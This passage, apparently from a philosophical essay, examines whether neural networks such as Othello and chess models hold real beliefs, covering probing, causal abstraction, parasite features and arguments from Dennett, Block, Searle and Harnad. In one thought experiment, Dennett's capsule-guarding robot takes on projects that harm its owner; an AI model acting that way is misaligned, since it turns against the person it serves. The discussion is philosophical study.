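4. Compare its predicted moves with the moves that would be legal if the disc on c3 were white.

If these activations did not affect the network's output, it would keep predicting moves for the old board and make an average of 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. After the intervention, the average was 0.12. The researchers also edited boards into arrangements that no legal game could produce. Errors on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06, even though the boards could not have appeared in the network's training data. Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results simply by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction their linear probe had found.

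This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the network's moves depend on the states that the scheme reads as discs. But the test covers only which moves are legal next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained Othello networks further on new tasks and studied what the networks carried over. When the networks reconstructed a board wrongly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. The networks' learning seems to have depended more on which moves were available than on the whole position, so a scheme that fits a network well when it predicts the next move may not describe what the network would use for another task.

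### Chess concepts and chess boards

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives the board as input, so finding the pieces represented inside it would not be surprising. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for less obvious concepts, such as king safety, threats and mobility. They took numerical scores for many of these from the chess engine Stockfish and trained linear probes to predict them from AlphaZero's activations at different layers and stages of training. The probes predicted many of the concepts much better after training than before. This shows only that the information is available in the activations. King safety is probably related to many other features of a position, so a probe could also succeed by reading those.

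Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not have. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected, looking for a direction in its activations that distinguished the two. To keep only concepts that could be taught, they showed examples to a weaker version of the network and tested whether it then chose better moves in other positions. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. This is a good test of a scheme, since a gratuitous concept should not help anyone with positions they haven't seen. With only four players, however, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual puzzles.

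*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) is the closest chess counterpart to the Othello experiment. Karvonen trained language models to predict the next character in written records of human games. Linear probes, again using labels relative to the side to move, read the contents of about 99 per cent of squares. When Karvonen erased a piece from the internal board, about nine in ten of the model's moves were legal on the edited board, compared with about four in ten without the intervention. He also found a direction related to the players' skill, and adding it to the activations raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

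Look-ahead is closer to what people mean when they say that a player saw a forced mate. Leela Chess Zero normally searches through many possible continuations, but its network can also propose a move in a single pass, without searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network considers later moves when it does this. They chose tactical puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing its activations for one square at a time with those from the altered position.

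Replacing the activations for the square where the solution's third move would land unusually damaged Leela's choice of the *first* move. Some parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. These results are good evidence that Leela uses look-ahead in some positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the researchers had selected puzzles that call for it.

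Later tests have complicated this account. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though the effects varied greatly with the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela would have played if its calculation had stopped at each layer. The middle layers sometimes had the right solution to a puzzle, but later layers replaced it with a safer move. An interpreter who says that Leela "saw" the winning move therefore has to specify a layer, and the claim may be true of the middle layers even when Leela plays a different move.

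### Mappings that fit any network

Intervention tests compare a network with an algorithm it might be carrying out. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding state in the network always have matching effects. To find that state, researchers train an *alignment map*, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers without losing any information. They run the network on two inputs, copy one of the new numbers from the second run into the first, convert the list back into activations, and check the output. If the alignment is right, the output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap.

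The most serious criticism is that if the map may take any form, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their proof assumes that the number of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some setting of the activations at each layer would produce any given output, that the network has enough units for the algorithm's variables, and that the network gives the right answers.

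The first assumption means that the activations always identify the input, and the second means that a suitable setting exists for whatever output the algorithm requires. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify which inputs supplied the numbers in a swapped list and convert that list into a setting that produces the required output. The network's output then matches the algorithm's under every intervention, as the theorem requires, but the map has done the calculation. Putnam's rock had no causal structure to match the automaton's, whereas this mapping passes a causal test.

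The experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, a language model is told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Using flexible maps, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also found matches in trained models that were too small to learn it. The largest model began to succeed only after about 3,000 steps of training, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it nearly perfectly from the start. A linear map gave a good match only once the model performed the task well.

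### Restricting the map

One natural restriction is to allow only linear maps. The last result suggests that linear maps follow what a network has learned more closely, and the Othello probe with owner labels would meet this restriction. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Real representations also may not be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small networks that were trained to repeat sequences of symbols and stored the symbols in a way that no linear map could separate.

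Linear maps can also produce gratuitous results, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes. One direction in a language model's activations may distinguish sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, and another may control whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs do not agree with gender, so a competent model does not need to connect these directions, but a linear map can still connect them.

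For a simplified example, let $x$ be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let the model predict a singular verb when $y$ is negative and a plural one when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $y$ starts at −1. The map replaces $x$ and $y$ with the two numbers $3x + y$ and $3x - y$. An experimenter then copies the first of these from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence and converts back:

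| State | $x$ | $y$ | $3x + y$ | $3x - y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" sentence | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| "Woman" sentence | +1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Man" sentence after the swap | 0 | +2 | 2 | −2 |

Since $y$ is now positive, the model predicts a plural verb. The copied number appears to be a feature by which the subject's gender determines the verb, but the model doesn't use gender this way without the intervention. The paper calls this a *parasite feature*, and reports using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to find one for gender and verbs in a real language model.

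The same thing can happen with a more plausible hypothesis than the gender rule. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one into the tens column. The language model Llama 3.1 8B answers such sums correctly 99.1 per cent of the time, and researchers used the slightly more flexible map to find a number inside it that seemed to store the carry. When they replaced this number with the one from a sum without a carry, the model answered 81 instead of 91. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, about the same as after deleting two random dimensions. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Stronger evidence against the hypothesis is that the same signal could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten. A map that fits the wrong amounts as easily as the right one gives little support to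 the hypothesis about carrying, just as a probe that can learn random tags gives little support to the hypothesis it tests.

The paper also compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that changed the output. The two were at right angles for both parasite features, but they could be lined up for ordinary agreement in number between subject and verb.

Geiger and colleagues recommend a different limit. They accept that even a very complicated map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map would allow someone to control the network. But they argue that not every such claim explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and an investigator says she does so by comparing "sameness" within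 each pair. The child should then also succeed with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she fails, whatever the investigator found represents sameness only for some kinds of picture.

Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed a test of this sort, in which the training and test sentences used different people's names. But the maps often worked on new examples that resembled the old ones, so testing them only on similar sentences would not have revealed the problem, just as new sums did not expose Clever Hans. The impossible Othello boards are a better test because they differ from every board in the network's training.

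*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. To say that a particular group of activations means "the disc on c3 is mine", an interpreter must also assign separate parts of the network to separate variables, much as Chalmers required separate regions for the components of his automata.

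### Standards for an inner belief

Suppose the network really does represent the board. It is a further question whether it believes that a disc is on c3. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an inner representation of belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Although they have language models in mind, the standards can be applied to the Othello network:

| Standard | What it requires | The Othello network |
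|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about what the system should know | The owner labels are right for over 99% of squares |
| Coherence | Its contents fit together | No square can be both "mine" and "theirs", but the probe guarantees this |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | The owner labels work on every turn, while a linear reading by colour does not |
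| Use | The system relies on it in what it does | Editing a disc changes the predicted moves |

No standard is sufficient by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that many structures inside a language model will be roughly coherent without being beliefs, and that those accurate on familiar sentences may fail elsewhere. A method can also satisfy a standard trivially, as the table shows. The probe must choose exactly one state for each square, so it can never produce the contradiction that would count against the network. A better test of coherence would be to read the board from the network before and after a move and check whether the right discs had turned over.

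Uniformity is a demanding requirement for language models because they deal with many subjects. It would also allow an investigator to read a model's beliefs in an area where she doesn't know the right answers. If the representation changes with the subject or the role a prompt assigns, she may have no stable way to read those beliefs.

Geiger and colleagues also consider the requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong, which the four standards do not list separately. Suppose the network treats a disc on c3 as "mine" in one unusual position when it is really "theirs". An interpreter can say that the network misrepresents the disc. She can also say that the state meant "mine, or theirs in that one position" all along, in which case it is accurate. The second reading fits the network better because it includes the exception, but if she handles every error this way, the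 network can never misrepresent anything. To keep the first reading, she has to accept a slightly worse fit in return for a scheme that is simpler or more useful in new positions.

The program that got its queen out early would not meet these standards, because it has no inner state for them to apply to. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require such a state. Dennett's designer needed only to find the attribution useful for chasing the queen.

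## Whether a good fit shows real mental content

An interpreter who has tested her scheme on many games may want to conclude that the machine really does believe its queen is under attack. Her argument goes as follows:

1. A scheme that she fixed in advance fits the machine's conduct in many new cases.
2. A scheme that matched nothing about the machine would rarely fit so well.
3. So the scheme probably captures a real pattern in the machine's conduct.
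4. To have mental content is to show a pattern of this kind.
5. So the machine probably has the beliefs and goals that the scheme assigns to it.

Anyone can check the first premise against a record of the machine's moves. A counting argument supports the second, since a randomly chosen wrong table of meanings for a chess machine's marks would almost certainly fail within 44 plies. The third step may establish little. Clever Hans's taps followed a real pattern, but the horse was responding to people's posture. Some rival schemes, such as one that treats the machine as a player who wants to lose, capture the same pattern as the favoured scheme, and no trial can rule them out.

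The fourth step, which I will call the *pattern premise*, is a philosophical claim. Suppose two people agree about every move the machine has made or would make, and about every number in its memory. One says it believes its queen is under attack, and the other says it only behaves as if it did. Watching more games would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what a belief is.

### Belief as a predictable pattern

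Dennett (1981) gives the best-known defence of the pattern premise in *True Believers*. He holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that it has whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

If any good fit were enough to show belief, even a lectern would seem to have beliefs. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose the belief and desire to match. In a typical chess position, by contrast, attributing beliefs and desires to a player narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones, which most observers could not do in any other way.

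But whether an observer needs to attribute beliefs to predict behaviour depends on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict people's behaviour particle by particle, without attributing beliefs to anyone. If belief were only an aid for weaker predictors, people would have beliefs from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'.

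Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose one of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicts the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see that these are all ways of placing the same order has missed a real pattern.

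Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens after a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, asks her husband whether he is bringing the boss home within the hour, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian. He admits a flaw in the story, because a Martian who competes with a human is already treating one human as a believer.

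The example shows that the regularities exist whether or not a particular observer notices them, but not that having beliefs consists in displaying them. A critic can accept everything in the story and still say that beliefs are the inner causes of the regularities. Dennett himself considers the pattern in behaviour beyond serious doubt, but he thinks it is only a plausible, unproven hypothesis that a matching pattern of sentence-like states in the brain produces it. On his view, people would have beliefs even if that hypothesis were false.

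Under his criterion, what is inside a system still matters. We could grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But an engineer could connect the same device to different equipment and use it to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little about the device itself that makes its states about temperature. Suppose the engineer then gives it eyes that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition connects its states to more of the world and to one another, and reduces the number of other jobs it could do. Eventually only one interpretation is workable in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

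An ordinary chess program is an intermediate case. Its states have many connections with one another but few with anything outside the game, which is why Fodor could imagine a chess program with the same code as a war simulation.

### Real patterns and their rivals

Dennett proposed a general test for when a pattern is real, the shorter-description test, in *Real Patterns*, ten years after *True Believers*, which has no such test. He illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of these squares. An observer could predict what it will do by calculating every square at every step. If she guessed that it was playing chess, she could predict its moves with far less work by asking which move is best, though she would sometimes be wrong. The chess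 player counts as a real pattern, even though the grid contains only squares.

Later philosophers have tried to make the test more exact. Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other information. In the chess example, that other information might be the rules of the game.

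The test also allows for rival patterns. One observer may have a short description that makes many errors, while another has a longer one that makes fewer. If both are shorter than a complete list of the data, Dennett accepts both patterns as real and leaves the choice to the observer's purposes. He applies this to people as well, saying that when someone deceives himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes, although it is an objective fact that the best interpretations disagree. This weakens the conclusion of the argument from fit. The interpreter can say that the machine has the beliefs a good scheme assigns to it, but she can't conclude that everyone with a different scheme is wrong.

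Mölder (2018) defends a related view in *Mind Re-ascribed* with a comparison taken from Dennett. Scientists discovered that water is H₂O, so a liquid could look exactly like water and be something else. Dust has no such hidden nature, so anything that meets our ordinary standards for dust is dust. Mölder thinks mental states are like dust. If he is right, a machine that met all the ordinary standards for belief would have real beliefs, whatever we found inside it. Opponents of the pattern premise will say that belief is more like water, and the comparison gives them little reason to change their minds.

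### The adding machine

Cummins defends a similar premise about representation, but does not extend it to thought. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, asks how a machine can add, given that addition relates numbers and numbers are not physical states. What the machine physically does is turn button presses into displays. Call this function $g$. The machine adds if there is an interpretation $I$, which assigns numbers to button presses and displays, such that

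$$g(x) = y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad +(I(x)) = I(y).$$

For instance, pressing the buttons for 2 and 3 must produce a display that $I$ interprets as 5.

Cummins thinks the more important point is that the displays represent numbers because the machine adds, though the reverse explanation is also natural. If the buttons had the wrong labels and someone had crossed the display wires, we could find out what each display meant by looking for an interpretation under which the machine adds. In his view, there is no further fact to discover. With the wires crossed, a displayed "7" might mean four in the machine, even though it means seven to us.

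Cummins adds the condition that the computation has to happen in the machine, not in the interpretation. Suppose someone claims that the adding machine also multiplies. If she enters 2 and 2, it displays 4, which is the right product. But it also displays 4 when she enters 1 and 3, and she would have to interpret that 4 as 3. She can do so only by ignoring the display and multiplying the numbers herself. Cummins therefore allows only "direct" interpretations, although he admits that he can't define directness.

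Cummins has a similar difficulty with an interpretation that matches the usual one except that "5" stands for Richard Nixon. If we also change the addition function so that Nixon takes the place of five, the formula still holds. He rejects the changed function as "cooked up", but has no general account of what is wrong with it.

This account is close to the pattern premise, since it makes successful fit the whole basis of representation. Cummins gives the example of a bridge program containing the symbol "K-clubs". If the program plays badly enough, the symbol doesn't represent the king of clubs, whatever the programmer intended. But he limits the account to the kind of representation that computational theories need. He doubts that this kind is closely connected to the content of thoughts, so he could accept that a chess machine represents its queen without agreeing that it believes anything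 about the queen.

Egan limits the role of content further by distinguishing two kinds. In one of her examples, the vision scientist David Marr's theory, a device early in the visual system calculates how sharply light intensity changes across the image on the retina. The device's *mathematical content* consists of the calculation's numerical inputs and outputs. The same device could do the same calculation in an ear. The device's *cognitive content* depends on the task that theorists want to explain. Because the calculation helps an animal find the boundaries of objects, theorists say the device represents edges.

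An identical device on a planet where light behaves differently might respond to shadows instead. A textbook for both planets would need a word such as "edgedow" to cover edges and shadows, which would make the book harder to use on either planet. Egan concludes that cognitive content is an "intentional gloss" on the theory, not part of it, and that it helps people see how the calculation explains an ability they care about.

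Applied to chess, the theory would describe a calculation on numbers, and "it believes its queen is attacked" would be a gloss that relates the calculation to the game. An interpreter could justify the gloss by its fit and usefulness, without having to claim that the machine has a belief with that content as part of its nature.

### A machine that looks everything up

The pattern premise is in trouble if some system fits a scheme perfectly but for the wrong reason. The philosopher Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes such a system. It holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour, and programmers build it in three steps:

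1. They list every opening remark that somebody could type.
2. They write one sensible reply to each, of the kind that Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles might give.
3. They list everything the person could type next, write a reply to each of those, and continue until the hour is up.

Block's Aunt Bubbles machine looks up the conversation so far in its memory and prints the stored reply. If someone asks it to explain general relativity, it might answer, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." An interpretation scheme that treats the machine as Aunt Bubbles will fit its replies to whatever anyone types, including remarks that nobody has ever made. The machine therefore meets the requirement that Putnam's rock failed, which was to respond appropriately to inputs it could have received but didn't. But Block says the machine has the intelligence of a jukebox, because the programmers thought of every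 clever reply.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defines *psychologism* as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it. If this is right, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them is intelligent.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is not intelligent but thinks its use of language shows this. He compares the machine to a man who courts a woman by reciting poetry that someone else whispers to him. On this account, the example doesn't prove that inner processing matters.

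Block's machine could not exist, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. He replies that this doesn't matter for a definition of intelligence, which should hold in every conceivable case. His example therefore challenges the pattern premise as a statement of what mental content *is*, but it gives an interpreter much less reason to worry about a machine that someone has actually built.

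*Computationalism* discusses a smaller version that could exist, in which one device multiplies 4 by 7 by adding four sevens and another looks up 28 in a stored table. Dietrich denies that the second device multiplies, because somebody must already have worked out the products to fill the table. Yet he says that if nobody could open the devices, and they matched even in speed and heat output, it would be reasonable to say that both multiply.

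### Perfect chess by retrieval

Chess has a real counterpart to Block's machine. An *endgame tablebase* stores the result, under best play, of every position with a small number of pieces. To build one, a program starts with all the checkmates and works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force them. The positions left unmarked at the end are draws. To choose a move, a chess program looks up the position each legal move would lead to and picks a move with the best result. It doesn't need to search ahead or evaluate the position.

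Since 2018, the Syzygy tablebases have covered all endings with up to seven pieces, kings included, except positions where castling is still possible. They take up about 18 terabytes. There are about 424 trillion seven-piece positions, counting mirror images as one, and about ninety times as many with eight pieces. The computer scientist John Tromp estimates that chess has about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions, so the tablebases cover roughly one in $10^{30}$ of them.

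The intentional stance is less useful for predicting a program that plays from a tablebase when the ending is hard. If the program has a king and queen against a lone king, an observer who assumes that it wants to win and understands the ending will always be right to predict that it won't leave the queen to be captured or give stalemate. But some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, and strong players cannot see the purpose of many of them. The observer can still correctly predict that the program will play a winning move, but she may need the tablebase herself to know which moves win.

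The positions described above give different answers about such a program:

| Position | What it implies about the tablebase player |
|---|---|
| Dennett | It has a simple sort of belief and desire wherever the stance helps to predict it. Its few links to the world put it near the thermostat. |
| Cummins | It represents chess positions, since an interpreter can read them off directly. Whether it has thoughts is a separate question. |
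| Egan | "It wants to checkmate" is a useful gloss on a look-up procedure. |
| *Computationalism* | It computes a look-up function. The program that filled the tables solved the endings. |
| Block | Its play is perfect, but the way it produces its moves is unintelligent. |

Many people will agree with Block, since it is hard to believe that a table wants anything. But the fact that the table only retrieves its moves may not be the only reason for doubt. A simple program that solved the same endings by searching would hardly seem more likely to want to win, perhaps because it, like the table, could do nothing else.

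An observer can also tell from behavior alone that the tablebase has limits. If she adds an eighth piece, the tables have no entry, whereas a program that searches can continue. A table for the whole game would be too large to build. At the storage rate of the Syzygy files, it would need about $2 \times 10^{43}$ bytes, and if a one-terabyte drive weighed a gram, the drives would weigh about 3,500 times as much as the Earth.

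Dennett makes a similar point about brains. Having to handle slightly more inputs or words can make a system enormously more complicated, so a finite brain that handles so many must rely on compact general principles. If a machine of ordinary size plays well from any position an opponent sets up, the interpreter can therefore rule out a complete table without opening the machine. The breadth of the fit is thus evidence about the machine's internal workings, though it doesn't show that they amount to belief.

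### Meaning in the interpreter's eye

The most influential objection applies even to machines that do more than look things up. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the instructions are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, even though he knows no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either. In the same way, a man could send out winning chess moves without knowing that they had anything to do with a game.

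A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man in it does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still understand no Chinese. This exchange ends in a stalemate, because defenders of the program can say that the man would then contain a second understanding that he could not report, and Searle finds this incredible. Others suggested connecting the program to a robot's cameras and limbs, but Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

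In *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, Harnad (1990) makes the same complaint about interpretation in general. Replying to *Computationalism*, he calls it mere hermeneutics, or interpretation for its own sake. He argues that being X is different from being interpretable as X. A believer can interpret a wafer as the body of Christ, and an astrologer can interpret the stars as promising money. When someone says that a chess program moved because it *thought* it should get its queen out early, Harnad asks what the thinking consists in.

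He proposes replacing every meaningful symbol in a description of a computer with "squiggle". Dietrich had argued that a computer treats a variable as meaningful because it looks up the variable's value. After the replacement, the description shows only that one squiggle leads the machine to another.

Harnad concedes that interpreting a symbol system is less arbitrary than astrology, because the interpretation has to be systematic. But he points out that every formal symbol system can be interpreted systematically, including the standard axioms of arithmetic, which nobody credits with thought. He suspects that a computer can simulate thinking without thinking, just as it can simulate a furnace without getting hot or simulate flight without flying. Symbols might acquire meanings of their own if the system they belonged to could pick out the things they stand for.

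The comparison with heating is open to question. A simulated furnace gives off no heat, but a simulated adding machine really adds, and a simulated chess player produces real chess moves. Harnad needs a reason to class thinking with heating rather than with adding and chess. His proposal about picking things out resembles Dennett's improved thermostat, as both men want symbols to have rich connections with the world. They disagree about whether anything else is needed. Harnad sees no reason to think that thought can exist without feeling, and he accepts that nobody can be completely certain from outside whether a system has a mind.

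Both objections rely on a distinction between *derived* and *original* meaning. The note "knight to f3" has derived meaning because it gets its meaning only from how people use it. A player's thought of moving the knight seems to have original meaning, since nobody has to interpret it. If a machine's states have only the meanings that its designers and users give them, then even the best possible fit shows only derived meaning.

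Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived meaning. He imagines a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect her sleeping capsule. With nobody to guide it for centuries, the robot has to find energy, recognise dangers, and make alliances with other robots. It may take on projects of its own, including some that harm its owner. Someone who believes in original meaning must say that all the robot's goals still derive from hers. Dennett argues that human beings are in much the same position, since natural selection built them to preserve their genes. So if derived meaning isn't real meaning, people don't have real meaning either.

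A defender of original meaning can answer that genes and natural selection don't mean anything, so people couldn't have derived their meanings from them. Human meaning would then be original even though it arose from a process without meaning. But that makes it harder to deny that the robot has original meaning too. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who defended original meaning, allowed that a machine might acquire it by learning from its surroundings after it was built. On this view, a chess network that learned from its own games may have a better claim to original meaning than a tablebase.

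In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland called this type of objection the "hollow shell" strategy. The objector claims that however well a machine acts as if it understands, it is only a hollow shell because it lacks some further ingredient, such as consciousness, original meaning, or caring about what happens. Better behaviour can't answer the objection, because the objector already grants that the machine behaves as well as anyone could ask. The objection may still be right, since people may well have an ingredient that some well-behaved machines lack. But unless the objector can say how to tell whether the ingredient is present, he can't show that a machine lacks it and his neighbour has it.

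### Language agents

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies several theories of belief and desire to *language agents*, which are programs built around a language model, with files that store the agent's observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Its main example is a group of agents that researchers placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

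According to *interpretationism*, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense given them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would connect the agent's many conversations if it did not have the goal of holding a party. According to *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. The agent again qualifies on the narrow version, which leaves out feelings, because a stored sentence about the party leads it to act in ways that would bring about the party.

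"Pure" interpretationism counts any suitable fit as enough, so it may attribute beliefs to thermometers. A "supplemented" version also requires that talk of beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. For a language agent, it is less obvious than it seems which explanation is better. A programmer can read the sentence about the party and see the program pass it to the language model, but she can't predict from this what the agent will say to each resident. Wide dispositionalism is also harder to satisfy than the pure version, because it includes conscious experience among the relevant dispositions. On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version, an agent with the right behaviour and thinking but no experience would be a borderline believer.

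This shows what several theories imply about language agents, but it does not make the theories more likely to be true. The agent's files also deserve some suspicion because they are in English. "You desire to hold a party" means something to anyone who reads it, as "K-clubs" did in the failed bridge program, whether or not it has that meaning in the agent. An experimenter could delete the sentence and see whether the invitations stop. If they stopped, Cummins would have good reason to say that the sentence represents a party in the agent. Harnad could still reply that one meaningless symbol had been controlling the others.
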